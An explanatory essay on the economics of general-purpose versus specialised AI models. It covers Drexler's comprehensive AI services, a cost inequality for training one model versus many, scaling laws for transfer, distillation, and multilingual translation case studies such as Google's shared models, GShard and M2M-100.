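# Why economic incentives favour very large general-purpose AI models over smaller specialised ones

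## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

Developers train a general-purpose AI model on broad data, such as a large share of the public web, and it can then do many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A specialised model does one task or serves one field, such as looking for tumours in chest X-rays or flagging suspicious card payments. Until the late 2010s almost every AI system in commercial use was specialised, and many people who thought about the future of AI expected that to continue. Instead, a handful of very large general models now write code, translate, answer customers and summarise contracts, and many products that look specialised run on one of these models.

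The claim is that developers build very large general models for economic reasons, because such models cost less to provide across many uses, or sell more easily, than a collection of small specialised ones. Alternatively, developers may have had no technical alternative, or the laboratories may have wanted general intelligence for its own sake and found customers afterwards.

### The vocabulary of cost

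The models in question are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, the developer runs many examples through it, adjusting the parameters each time to bring the output a little closer to the right one. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Language models process text in tokens, which are often pieces of words, and business customers usually pay by the token.

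Training cost is the one-off cost of making a model, and inference cost is the cost of running it each time it is used. If training costs F and each use costs c, the average cost per use over N uses is F/N + c. This average falls as N grows because the training cost is spread over more uses. A fall in cost per unit as a firm's output grows is called an economy of scale.

An economy of scope exists when producing two different things together costs less than producing them separately. A railway that carries passengers and freight on one track has economies of scope. A translation service with a billion users has large economies of scale but may have no economies of scope. High training costs and many customers are a reason to train one translation model instead of fifty that duplicate the same work, but they are not by themselves a reason to train that model for other tasks, such as writing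 poetry.

Fine-tuning and distillation blur the line between general and specialised models. Both often start from a foundation model, a general-purpose model that serves as the base for other models and products. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small amount of data for a particular use. A hospital's note-taking tool, for example, may be a foundation model with a few weeks of further training on medical records. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model often keeps much of the larger one's skill at the chosen task while costing far less to run. Both techniques can turn a general model into a specialised product, so anyone counting general and specialised models has to decide whether to classify such products by their use or by the model they came from.

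### Size, breadth and concentration

People who say that "big general models won" usually conflate how large a model is, how many tasks it covers and how few firms supply it, though these can vary independently.

A model's size is distinct from the range of tasks it can do. In 2020 Google engineers trained a network with 600 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-3, that only translated other languages into English (it used only a fraction of its parameters for any one word). The smallest text model in Meta's Llama 3.2 family, from 2024, has a little over one billion parameters and can run on a phone, but it can summarise, rewrite and answer questions on almost any subject, though not always well.

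A narrow task such as translation can require broad knowledge. A translator who knows nothing about sport, chemistry or human motives will make mistakes that a dictionary cannot fix. So a firm with no interest in general-purpose AI may still have good reason to build a very large model.

Market concentration is a separate issue from whether models are general or specialised. One cloud company can sell fifty narrow models, and hundreds of firms can host copies of one general model if its owner has published the parameters. The high cost of training the best models tends to limit the number of suppliers, whether those models are broad or narrow. Evidence that the market has few sellers is therefore weak evidence about which kind of model they have an incentive to make.

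The incentives that push developers towards models that are cheap to serve and easy to sell can be called deployment pressure. This pressure affects which models firms offer customers, and these may differ from the ones their researchers find most interesting or the ones that score highest on a test. It can push in different directions, since inference costs favour smaller models while the wish to sell one product to every kind of customer favours broader ones. A developer may well respond to both by distilling a large general model into a small general one.

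### Drexler's many services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) set out the fullest version of the older expectation. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. The economics of model-building was not his main subject. He circulated the text as a series of shared documents between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to colleagues in AI safety who pictured advanced AI as a single powerful agent, able to rewrite itself and pursue goals in the world. Drexler proposed thinking of it instead as a growing collection of services, an idea he called comprehensive AI services. Each service takes a bounded request, such as translating a page or designing a component, and returns a result. Some services coordinate others and some develop new ones, so the collection as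 a whole can in time do anything the imagined agent could.

Drexler also expected developers to achieve broad ability by joining focused components together. People learn organic chemistry and financial management separately, he argued, because the two subjects have little in common, and similar considerations apply to machines. He saw little reason to train one undifferentiated system for both witty conversation and skilful driving when researchers had trouble transferring learning even between similar games. "Generality is a challenge, not a default," he wrote of the systems of the time. Even where a single system did generalise strongly, he expected diminishing returns from extending it across the full range of human knowledge.

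Drexler did take the cost of training into account. He used the example of self-driving cars. When a fleet of N vehicles learns centrally, it gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time, and each vehicle bears 1/N of the training cost. He thought this argument from economies of scale was strong, but he made it for agents that share similar tasks. He doubted that dissimilar tasks would gain much from sharing a model. In the terms above, he accepted scale but was sceptical of scope, and the dispute over his report is about whether that scepticism was right.

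### Atari, cells and workers

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the same institute, put the case for specialisation more plainly on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The episode came out in 2020, but Garfinkel said in *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode* that it was recorded about a year earlier, which was before GPT-3.

His evidence from AI was that two specialised systems often outperform one system that does both jobs, or take less work to build. For example, researchers found it easier to make a separate program for each Atari video game than one program that played them all. He tentatively suggested that this might reflect a wider principle, since cells become more specialised in larger organisms, and workers do in larger and more complex economies. AI systems might also become more specialised as they multiplied and interacted.

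The Atari evidence was sound for its time, though it concerned systems that learned each game by playing it and had no broad prior knowledge. The analogies are weaker. Workers specialise in large part because people learn slowly and cannot transfer what they have learned directly to others. Drexler himself pointed out that children spend millions of person-years every year learning elementary mathematics, because each child has to start afresh, whereas a trained network can be copied by downloading it. Much of the reason for dividing labour among people disappears when the same learning doesn't have to be repeated. The biological analogy may even support the opposite conclusion. A liver cell and a nerve cell carry the same genome and use different parts of it, which looks more like two fine-tuned versions of one foundation model than two separate designs.

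Running cost is the part of the analogy that survives. A lawyer who also knows medicine does not charge extra to draft a will, but a large network may have to process every token through parameters that the task does not need, unless its designers have arranged things otherwise. Garfinkel soon added considerations in favour of generality, including the shortage of training data for many narrow tasks.

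### A test by cost

GPT-3 made it possible to state the question more precisely. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token in a text, yet it performed decently on translation, question answering and a range of other language tasks. One proposal made that year was to compare costs instead of arguing from analogy. The comparison would start with a representative set of language tasks and add up the cost of developing and using a suite of narrow systems that covers them. It would then calculate the same cost for one general model that does every task at the same level of competence. If the general model is cheaper, the market will probably adopt it, and if the suite is cheaper, specialisation should persist. OpenAI had already published GPT-3's scores next to those of the best existing systems, so the performance half of the comparison was available.

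The proposal also took convenience into account. Customers of GPT-3 can write instructions in English instead of learning the commands of a narrow translation service, and then those of another service for the next task. They can also ask for something that no narrow system has been built to do, and give a few examples of what they want. Customers could therefore choose a general model even at a somewhat higher price.

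This comparison suits the question but is hard to carry out. It requires equal competence, but GPT-3 trailed the best specialised systems on many tasks, and showing that a worse product is cheaper would not settle the question. The choice of tasks matters just as much. A suite of specialised systems has an excellent chance of being cheaper if it must cover three tasks, but very little chance if it must cover three thousand, so the result depends on how many different things customers want. Another difficulty in 2020 was that many of the best "narrow" language systems were fine-tuned versions of broadly trained models such as Google's T5. If the systems in the suite all derive from one such model, the suite's cost already includes the cost of a general model, and the comparison becomes one between using the general model as it is and adapting it first, rather than between general and specialised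 development.

### What did Drexler predict?

By 2023, with GPT-4 on sale, critics were arguing that foundation models had changed Drexler's picture. They understood him to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, using as little computation as would do the job, and that automation would spread from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive. That made sense when training budgets were tiny. Once good performance required a very expensive training run, it became wasteful to repeat the run for every task when most of the cost could be paid once and shared across tasks. The critics, Matthew Barnett prominent among them, also concluded that only a few firms would be able to supply the leading foundation models. They still expected some specialisation, because a firm that has fine-tuned a model for one job will want to shrink it to save on inference.

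Defenders replied that Drexler had made no forecast about market power, and that a single company could run all of the services. They added that GPT-4 was itself a bounded service that answered requests, much as he had described. Others were unpersuaded because they had read him as describing an economy of modular tools from many sources, whereas a few laboratories had each produced one big model.

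The text supports the defenders on concentration. Drexler said his model was compatible with both centralised and decentralised development, and he thought automating research would further advantage firms with proprietary tools and large resources. He pictured the space of possible tasks as a floor and services as tiles laid over it, some large and some small. He suggested that a developer facing a new task might look for a network already trained on a similar one and fine-tune it, so it is too crude to describe his model as training everything from scratch.

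The critics have the stronger case on breadth. Drexler allowed for broad services, but he gave reasons to expect narrow ones, and he thought that matching tasks to services well would make it less urgent to broaden any single model. He cited a translation network in which thousands of small "experts" had divided the work among themselves during training, and many large models now have a similar design. But nobody trains those experts separately or sells them one by one, so they don't rescue his forecast. For an economic question, the unit is what a developer pays to train and what a customer buys, which is the whole network. Drexler has since acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, while noting how readily firms adapt general models to particular jobs.

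His mistake, if he made one, was in his empirical estimate of how much a model gains on one task from training on others. His evidence came mostly from systems that shared little between tasks, and GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, appeared a month after the report.

People who think economic incentives favour very large general-purpose models rely on three arguments. The efficiency argument is that training one model for many tasks costs less than training a separate model for each, because the tasks share one training bill and what the model learns from one can help with others. The generality argument is that real work keeps producing requests nobody planned for, so buyers will pay for a model with broader abilities than any of their planned tasks requires. The platform argument is that a developer who sells access to a model, and lets other firms build products on it, earns money from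 uses it didn't have to foresee, and earns more the wider the range of products the model can support.

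## When is one general model cheaper to build than many specialised ones?

The efficiency argument starts from the cost of building models. Suppose a firm, or a whole economy, wants AI to do n tasks, each to a given standard. It can build a separate model for each task, at a cost of F₁ for one, F₂ for the next and so on. Or it can train one general model at a cost of F and then adapt it to each task i, at a further cost of aᵢ. Adaptation may mean fine-tuning, or only writing and testing a good set of instructions. The general route is cheaper when

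F + (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) < F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ

or, after moving the adaptation costs to the right-hand side,

F < (F₁ − a₁) + (F₂ − a₂) + … + (Fₙ − aₙ).

Each bracket is the amount saved on one task by adapting the general model instead of building a separate one. To be worth building, the general model has to cost less than the total of these savings. If adapting it for some task would cost more than building a separate model, the firm builds the separate model and leaves that task out of the sum. The general model can still be worth building if the savings on the remaining tasks exceed its cost.

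### A trillion dollars per task

Barnett's 2023 criticism of Drexler included an example with invented numbers, in which it costs $1 trillion to build a model for any one task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving. A general model in the example costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task.

| Number of tasks | Separate models | One general model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
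| 1 | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion |
| 2 | $2,000 billion | $1,001 billion |
| 10 | $10,000 billion | $1,009 billion |

The two routes cost the same for one task, and the general route saves $999 billion on each additional task. Barnett was mainly interested in timing. On the general route, companies can automate almost nothing until someone has spent the $999 billion, but soon afterwards they can automate almost any task.

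The example makes a single task nearly as expensive as general ability, so the general model is bound to be cheaper. If each separate model costs $100 billion instead, the specialised route is slightly cheaper for ten tasks, but the general model is cheaper for eleven. At $10 billion each, the general model is cheaper only if there are more than 111 tasks. When all tasks cost the same, the break-even number is F/(Fᵢ − aᵢ), which rises very fast as the cost of a separate model falls towards the cost of adaptation. Expensive adaptation also raises the break-even number. With ten tasks and separate models at $1 trillion each, the specialised route is cheaper once adaptation costs more than about $900 billion per task.

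Real adaptation costs are far below that share. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, cite an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4 and judge fine-tuning to be far cheaper, though they found exact figures hard to obtain. Labelled examples can raise the cost, but the customer often already has them. A healthcare provider, for instance, can fine-tune a model on its own treatment records, which the developer would have to buy.

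The customer also doesn't have to pay F, the cost of building the general model. A hospital that can rent or download a finished general model compares aᵢ, the cost of adapting it, with Fᵢ, the cost of building a specialised one, and will nearly always adapt. Its choice doesn't show that the inequality holds for the economy as a whole, because the developer's investors may never recover F.

### Shared structure and scarce data

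A general model is cheap to adapt when it has already learned most of what the task requires. A contract summariser and a customer-service assistant both need grammar, ordinary vocabulary and some sense of what people usually mean. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, tested the effect of overlap with made-up phone books, each with 80,000 random names and numbers. They trained one very small network on two books together, then split it into two copies and trained each copy on its own book. When the books were identical, more joint training was always better. When the books shared half their entries or none, and total training was limited, recall was highest if joint training made up 20 to 40 per cent of the total. More joint training than that reduced recall, because one small network could not store both books.

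Phone numbers are an extreme case because knowing one doesn't help a model learn another. Most subjects people write about have more in common than phone numbers do.

A general model can be cheaper to build even for a single task if data for that task is scarce. Garfinkel's example was a system that writes Shakespearean sonnets. Shakespeare's 1609 collection has only 154, and a network trained only on those would learn to recite them, so the developer has to train it on general English first and then fine-tune it on the sonnets. If there were a trillion sonnets, Garfinkel thought, the best and most efficient method would be to train on sonnets alone. With 154, Fᵢ is effectively infinite, because no budget will produce a good model from so few poems. Many commercial tasks have the same problem. An insurer may have a few thousand past complaints about one type of policy, which is plenty for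 fine-tuning but far too few to train a language model from scratch.

### How much carries over?

Researchers began to measure these effects systematically around 2020. That year Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computation. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave the relationship the form that most later work starts from:

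L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training tokens, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. Relationships like this are called scaling laws. Developers can use them to forecast a large model's loss from small trial runs, which makes a large F less risky.

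Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, applied the same approach to adaptation. They trained some networks on Python code from scratch and others on English text first and Python afterwards. They then worked out how much extra Python a from-scratch network of the same size would have needed to match the adapted one. For a network with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, it was about 1,000 times as much as the adapted network had seen. As long as Python was scarce, the results fitted a simple rule:

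transferred data = k × (task data)^0.18 × (parameters)^0.38

where k is a constant. Dividing both sides by the task data gives the factor by which English training multiplies the Python. Ten times as much Python cuts this factor by between six and seven times, so general training is worth most to people with few examples. Size matters too. Under these conditions a network ten times larger was worth about as much as a hundred times more task data, which is one of the few direct links between the case for general models and the case for very large ones.

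With more than about 100 million characters of Python, the smallest networks, which had a million parameters, did better when trained from scratch than when trained on English first. The networks that started with English never caught up, however much more Python they saw. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification and warned that large models might behave differently. They had tested only one target language, with settings chosen for English. Their calculations also mostly leave out the cost of the English training, which is fair for someone who downloads a finished model but not for whoever pays for that training.

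Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, looked for the limit of what general training can do. He took a model with 2.8 billion parameters at 15 stages of its general training and fine-tuned it on small samples of five kinds of material, among them recent mathematics papers, emails from the energy company Enron and the genome of a house cat. The results fitted

L = (A/p^α + G)/d^β + E

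where p is the amount of general training, d is the amount of task data, and the other letters are constants fitted afresh for each kind of material. As p grows, A/p^α shrinks towards zero but G stays. He called G the transfer gap. It was 0.17 for the mathematics papers and 2.57 for a set of invented biographies from a fictional world. When the gap is small, a developer does best to spend on general training, and when it is large, on collecting examples of the task. The adaptation cost aᵢ therefore has a floor that longer general training cannot remove, at least at a fixed model size, which is all he tested. His samples had at most 1,100 tokens, so the individual values deserve little weight.

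### Does a larger model pay for itself?

Scaling laws relate a model's size to its loss, not to what customers will pay for it, so they don't prove that larger models are better business. Suppose the part of the loss that depends on size is proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and α is, for illustration, 0.3. Each tenfold increase in parameters then halves that part of the loss, so each improvement is half as big as the one before. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where D is the number of training tokens, so a developer who increases the data in step with the parameters needs a hundred times as much computation for each improvement.

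Whether further training is worth the cost depends on what customers will pay for the improvement, which scaling laws don't predict. A small fall in loss could be very valuable if it lets the model write code that runs, or worth nothing if customers already find the product good enough. The developer should stop when another dollar of training brings in less than a dollar of extra profit, which could happen early or late on the same scaling curve.

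In practice, developers often build models smaller than the optimal size given by Hoffmann's formula, which finds the mix of parameters and data that achieves the lowest loss for a given training budget. Seto and colleagues point out that developers now train even models with fewer than 7 billion parameters on 4 to 30 trillion tokens, far more than the formula gives for models of that size. This is a poor use of training money if the aim is the lowest possible loss, but it makes sense for a firm that wants a small model because it is cheaper to run.

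A better reason to build a larger model is that it has to do more things. The inequality treats F as fixed, but F may rise as tasks are added, because a broader model may need to be larger. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments covering more than 400 languages. At a given size and amount of data, models that learned more languages tended to predict each one worse, and the decline was smaller in larger models. A developer who adds tasks must therefore accept some interference between them or pay for a bigger model. Adding a task lowers the total cost only if it raises F by less than the saving, Fᵢ − aᵢ. A general model could easily satisfy the overall inequality and still include tasks that fail this test, in which case several fairly broad models would be cheapest.

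### When should a specialist train its own model?

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) dispute the common assumption that fine-tuning somebody else's model is the cheapest way to get a specialised one. The paper comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation to people who train models and so has a commercial interest in the question. The researchers trained models with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly web text. In some runs they replaced up to 5 per cent of the web text with specialised material (music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs). They had only about 300 million tokens of each, so the largest share meant repeating the same material some 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the specialised material, whether or not its earlier training had included any.

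The models trained on the material early had a final loss 0.8 per cent lower in chemistry, 1.5 per cent lower in proofs and 2.0 per cent lower in music. These small gains matter because scaling curves are so flat at this stage that the ordinary route needed 1.4 to 1.75 times as many general training tokens to match them. In proofs, the early-mixing model beat a fine-tuned model three times its size. In music it closed 81 per cent of the gap between the two sizes, and in chemistry only 23 per cent. Baek and colleagues think the benefit comes from less memorisation. A model trained only on a small dataset soon starts to memorise it, but it can go through the same examples many more times before this happens if they are scattered through general text.

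A specialised model is cheaper to run because it is smaller, but it needs heavy use before the savings cover the cost of the extra training. Baek and colleagues put the break-even point at about a trillion tokens served. A firm that handles a million requests a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would need almost three years to reach it, and by then a better general model would probably be available.

Mixing specialised data in early also helps less when the general data already cover the subject. In a test on English-to-Japanese translation, the gain from early mixing fell from about 5 per cent to about 2 per cent as the share of Japanese in the general text rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent. With 30 million specialised tokens or fewer, early mixing could make the final model worse if the general training was long. The firms with the best case for training their own model are therefore those with hundreds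 of millions of tokens of unusual private material and an enormous volume of work. Bloomberg may have thought it was such a firm when it trained a 50-billion-parameter financial model on about 700 billion tokens.

These specialised models were still trained largely on general text. At least 95 per cent of the tokens in the DatologyAI runs came from the web, and nearly half of Bloomberg's came from outside its financial collection. *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni, 2025) found that a small specialised corpus can be enough to give a model useful internal representations of text. Whether adding general text helped depended on how closely the task resembled the specialised material. But fluent writing is harder to achieve than useful representations, and the sonnet problem remains for anyone who wants a model that writes fluently.

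### General training, narrow deployment

The main objection to the efficiency argument is that it applies to training, and customers may never use the general model itself. A developer can pay F once, adapt the model to each task, then shrink each version and discard the abilities that the task doesn't need. Garfinkel raised this reservation about his own sonnet example. Barnett thought the right amount of shrinking would depend on the job, since an AI chief executive might need as much breadth as possible, while an acceptable translator could probably manage with far less computation.

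Seto and colleagues turned this third option into a training method. They sorted web text into 16 clusters by subject, trained one model on everything, then made 16 copies and trained each on its own cluster. A simple program sends each new text to the most suitable copy. If the shared stage uses D tokens and each of K copies then gets D′, the total is D + K × D′, which is the general side of the inequality with every aᵢ equal. At large budgets, a single model needed up to 50 times as much data to match the loss of the best split. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because even a slight improvement takes a vast amount of data on the flat part of a scaling curve. It also leaves out the work of keeping 16 models ready for use. Still, splitting was better beyond a certain training budget, which was higher for larger models. As budgets grew, the best plan put more tokens into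 shared training but a smaller share of the total.

A general model can also help train a specialised one, which learns to predict the general model's outputs. This is called distillation. In *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026), Singh, Garjani and colleagues trained a vision model for a single building, using the kind of data a household robot might collect there. With ordinary sensor data alone, it did worse than a leading general vision model trained on internet images. When they also trained it to predict the internal outputs of several general models, it outperformed all of them inside that building. However, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that ordinary training always overtakes distillation once the small model has enough computation or data. Distillation is therefore more attractive to a firm that wants a small model quickly and cheaply than to one that can afford to train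 it for a long time.

Specialised models have a recurring cost that the inequality leaves out. Each one inherits the limits of the general model it was adapted from, so when a better general model appears, the firm must either pay aᵢ again or keep using a weaker model. A firm with fifty specialised models faces this cost for each of them. If general models improve quickly enough, a new one may outperform a specialised model without any adaptation, before the specialised model has earned back its cost.

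## What happened when one translation model replaced many?

Machine translation is a good test of the efficiency argument because it divides into narrow, countable tasks. Translating German into English is one task, and translating English into German is another. With N languages there are N(N − 1) such tasks, since each language can be translated into N − 1 others. Ten languages make 90 tasks, and a hundred make 9,900. Until about 2016, developers built nearly every neural translation system for a single pair of languages.

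Nobody trained the 9,900 models needed to translate directly between 100 languages in every direction. Instead, systems usually went through English, translating a Portuguese sentence into English and then into Spanish. This needs only two models per language, one into English and one out of it, but it doubles the translation time and carries any mistake from the first step into the second. Google supported over 100 languages, so even with this shortcut it needed more than 200 models. Its engineers would have to train and host them all, and retrain them whenever the design improved.

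### One extra token

Google's engineers described an alternative in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). They added a token to the start of each source sentence to specify the target language, mixed examples from several language pairs, and trained one network on the mixture without changing the network's design. The network learned to translate into the language specified by the token, using a shared vocabulary of about 32,000 word pieces. They didn't add a token for the source language because the network could nearly always identify it from the text.

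Earlier researchers had often given each language its own encoder or decoder (the parts of the network that read the source text and write the translation), so their systems grew with every language. A token costs almost nothing, so aᵢ, the cost of adapting the shared model to each task in the efficiency argument's inequality, is close to zero. The comparison is then between F, the cost of the shared model, and the total cost of the separate ones.

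The engineers tried this on 12 language pairs from Google's translation service: English to and from French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Korean. The 12 separate models had 255 million parameters each, or about 3 billion in all. The engineers scored every model with BLEU, an automatic measure from 0 to 100 of how many word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one. BLEU scores can be compared between systems on the same test, but not between languages.

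| Model | Parameters | Average change in BLEU | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 separate models | 3 billion in total | – | – |
| One shared model | 255 million | −1.72 | −5.6% |
| One shared model | 367 million | −1.43 | −4.7% |
| One shared model | 499 million | −0.95 | −3.1% |
| One shared model | 650 million | −0.76 | −2.5% |

The engineers reported that training a shared model took about a twelfth of the computation used to train the 12 separate ones. That figure is most accurate for the smallest shared model. Larger models need more computation per example, so the 650-million-parameter version would need nearer a fifth if it saw the same number of examples. Even a fifth is a large saving for a small average loss in quality. The loss was uneven, however. With the largest shared model, the English-to-Spanish score rose slightly, from 34.50 to 34.70, while the English-to-German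 score fell from 26.43 to 24.01. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the shared models, because for each language pair they saw as little as a twelfth of the data that the separate model had seen.

The 650-million-parameter model is about five times smaller than the 12 models combined, so it is easier to store and maintain. But each sentence now passes through 650 million parameters instead of 255 million, or about 2.5 times as many. Sharing one model therefore reduced the cost of training but, at the best quality, increased the amount of arithmetic in each translation. The engineers claimed that this increase is partly offset because a shared model can process requests in different languages in one batch, which makes better use of the machines.

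The shared model could also translate between languages it had never seen paired. One model, trained only to translate between English and Spanish and between English and Portuguese, scored 24.75 when translating Portuguese directly into Spanish. Going through English with separate models scored 30.91, and a dedicated Portuguese–Spanish model scored 31.50. When the engineers trained the shared model a little further, on about a tenth of the dedicated model's data, it reached 31.77. Without training on the pair, results between unrelated languages were poor. Spanish to Japanese scored 9.14, about half the score for going through English. Still, the shared model gave Google rough translation for pairs it had not built a product for, and a way to make it good with little extra training.

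### How interference creates a demand for size

Three years later, *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 103 languages, using 25 billion pairs of matching sentences to and from English. The amount of data per language ranged from 35,000 sentence pairs to about 2 billion. The team also trained a separate model for each of the 204 translation directions, most with about 375 million parameters. The table gives average BLEU for the 25 languages with the most data, the 52 in the middle and the 25 with the least.

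| Direction and model | Most data | Middle | Least data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Into English** | | | |
| Separate models | 37.61 | 31.41 | 21.63 |
| Shared, 400 million parameters | 33.85 | 30.25 | 26.96 |
| Shared, 1.3 billion, wide | 37.13 | 33.21 | 27.75 |
| Shared, 1.3 billion, deep | 37.47 | 34.63 | 31.21 |
| **From English** | | | |
| Separate models | 29.34 | 17.50 | 11.72 |
| Shared, 400 million parameters | 28.03 | 16.91 | 12.75 |
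| Shared, 1.3 billion, wide | 28.36 | 16.66 | 11.14 |
| Shared, 1.3 billion, deep | 29.46 | 17.67 | 12.52 |

Transfer, the gain on one task from training on others, was largest for the languages with the least data. Translations from these languages into English scored 21.63 with separate models and 26.96 with a shared model of about the same size. A few tens of thousands of sentences are too few for a network to learn to write English well, but the shared network was also trained on the English half of a hundred other collections.

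Interference is the loss in performance on one task when a model shares its limited capacity with other tasks. It lowered the score for the 25 languages with the most data by nearly four points, from 37.61 to 33.85. These languages gained little from the smaller languages' data but had to share parameters with them. Training adjusts the same parameters for every language, so a change that helps Finnish can harm German. A network with spare parameters can handle both well, but a smaller one has to compromise. When the team kept the model's size fixed and raised the number of languages from 10 to 25, 50 and 102, translation got worse for the ten languages that all four models covered.

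At a fixed model size, a developer can shift the loss from one group of languages to another by changing how often each appears in training, so improving translation for Yoruba may worsen it for French. When the 400-million-parameter model was trained on languages in proportion to the available data, the languages with the most data scored 34.60 into English, but those with the least scored only 18.14, worse than with separate models. When it was trained on all languages equally often, the score for the languages with the least data rose to 27.32, and the score for those with the most fell to 33.25.

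Adding parameters largely removed this conflict. The deep 1.3-billion-parameter model recovered to 37.47 for the largest languages, almost level with the separate models, and raised the smallest to 31.21. In *Exploring Massively Multilingual, Massive Neural Machine Translation*, Bapna and Firat (2019) say they built bigger networks because translation had got worse for the largest languages. A model with over 6 billion parameters improved translation by about 5 BLEU on average, and one with 50 billion improved it further. The models grew because their builders wanted to serve many languages without making translation worse for the most important ones.

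How a developer adds parameters also matters. The wide and deep models in the table are about the same size, but the wide one did much worse on the smallest languages. Translation out of English also gained far less than translation into it. Arivazhagan and colleagues suggested that transfer works better when many kinds of input lead to one kind of output. Every pair that ends in English trains the network to write English, but training it to write Finnish improves its written Thai much less.

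The team also tried to reduce interference without tripling the parameters, by training one 400-million-parameter model only on translation into English and another only on translation out of it. The into-English model scored 36.61, 33.66 and 30.56 on the three groups, within about a point of the deep 1.3-billion-parameter model on each. The out-of-English model also came within a point of the deep model, and was slightly better on the smallest languages. These two fairly general models, with 800 million parameters between them, did nearly as well as the one larger model, and each sentence passed through less than a third as many parameters.

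### A shared model that cost less and scored higher

The early shared models mostly saved money but translated somewhat less well. In 2020 Google showed that one model could be cheaper to train and better than a hundred separate ones. In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained the 600-billion-parameter network mentioned earlier, which translates 100 languages into English using a design called a mixture of experts. Every other layer contains up to 2,048 small sub-networks, the experts, and a gate sends each token to at most two of them. Adding experts increases the number of parameters but hardly changes the arithmetic for each token, whereas in a conventional, or dense, network every token passes through all the parameters.

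The team measured training cost in core-years, each equal to one core of Google's AI chips running for a year.

| Model | Parameters | Core-years of training | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate models | 0.4 billion each | 29 | 30.8 |
| Shared, dense | 2.3 billion | 235.5 | 36.9 |
| Shared, mixture of experts | 12.5 billion | 1.9 | 36.7 |
| Shared, mixture of experts | 37 billion | 6.1 | 39.0 |
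| Shared, mixture of experts | 150 billion | 15.5 | 43.7 |
| Shared, mixture of experts | 600 billion | 22.4 | 44.3 |

By this measure the largest model satisfied the inequality, since it cost about a quarter less to train than the separate models and scored 13.5 points higher. But the dense shared model cost eight times as much as all the separate models together. The design of the network therefore determined whether sharing saved money on training. A developer limited to dense models of this kind could have trained the separate models for much less, though with worse results.

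A developer who wanted only to outperform the separate models would not have needed the largest shared model. The smallest mixture of experts in the table beat them by 5.9 points with about a fifteenth of their training compute. Going from 150 billion to 600 billion parameters added only 0.6 points and took another 6.9 core-years.

The shared models in Lepikhin and colleagues' comparison were also much bigger than the separate ones, so it does not isolate the effect of sharing. For a language with tens of thousands of examples, a larger separate model would probably have memorised them, so the gain more likely came from transfer from other languages. For German or French, with billions of examples, a larger separate model might have closed much of the gap. But few firms would train such a large model for every language pair, and sharing one lets them spread its cost over a hundred languages.

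Adding experts also helped languages with plenty of data more than those with little. The dense model did better on the languages with the least data than a mixture of experts with about the same average score. Separate experts reduce interference by giving languages with more data capacity of their own, but they also shrink the part of the network that all languages share. This can weaken transfer to languages with little data, which was one of the main reasons for sharing a model.

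### Specialised parts inside shared models

Fan, Bhosale and colleagues at Facebook trained a single model, M2M-100, to translate in all 9,900 directions between 100 languages (*Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation*, 2020). They trained it on 7.5 billion sentence pairs they had collected, including many without English. With 1.2 billion parameters, it averaged 15.9 on directions that didn't involve English. Separate models averaged 8.3, and a shared model trained only on English pairs averaged 10.4 when it translated through English.

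The new directions made up 74 per cent of the data but did almost no harm to the old ones. Translation into English scored 31.2, compared with 31.0 for the model trained only on English pairs, and translation out of English scored 24.1, compared with 24.2. Adding tasks therefore doesn't always require a bigger model. The network had already learned these languages from their English pairs, so it already had much of what it needed for the new directions.

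Enlarging the dense model from 1.2 billion to 12 billion parameters raised average BLEU from 17.5 to 18.6 but cut training speed from 40,000 words per second to 3,500. Fan and colleagues judged that the gain did not justify the extra running time and memory. They got better results by giving some layers separate parts for different languages. Each of 28 languages with over 100 million sentences had its own part, and the others shared parts in 18 groups, mostly with languages that had similar vocabularies. A model with six such layers had 10 billion parameters but used only a fraction of them for each translation. It scored 19.2 and trained at 26,000 words per second. This design allowed some specialisation by language within a shared model that one developer trained and maintained.

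Fan and colleagues also ran an experiment that weakens the case for transfer. They compared a shared model for translating 11 Slavic languages into English with a separate model for each language. The shared model averaged 25.1 and the separate ones 23.1. They then gave the separate models the English text that the shared model had learned from, paired with machine-translated Slavic versions, and their average rose to 25.2. At least for this group, the extra English text could explain the shared model's whole advantage, and a developer could supply that text without sharing a model. The shared model was still simpler to maintain, since it replaced 11 separate ones.

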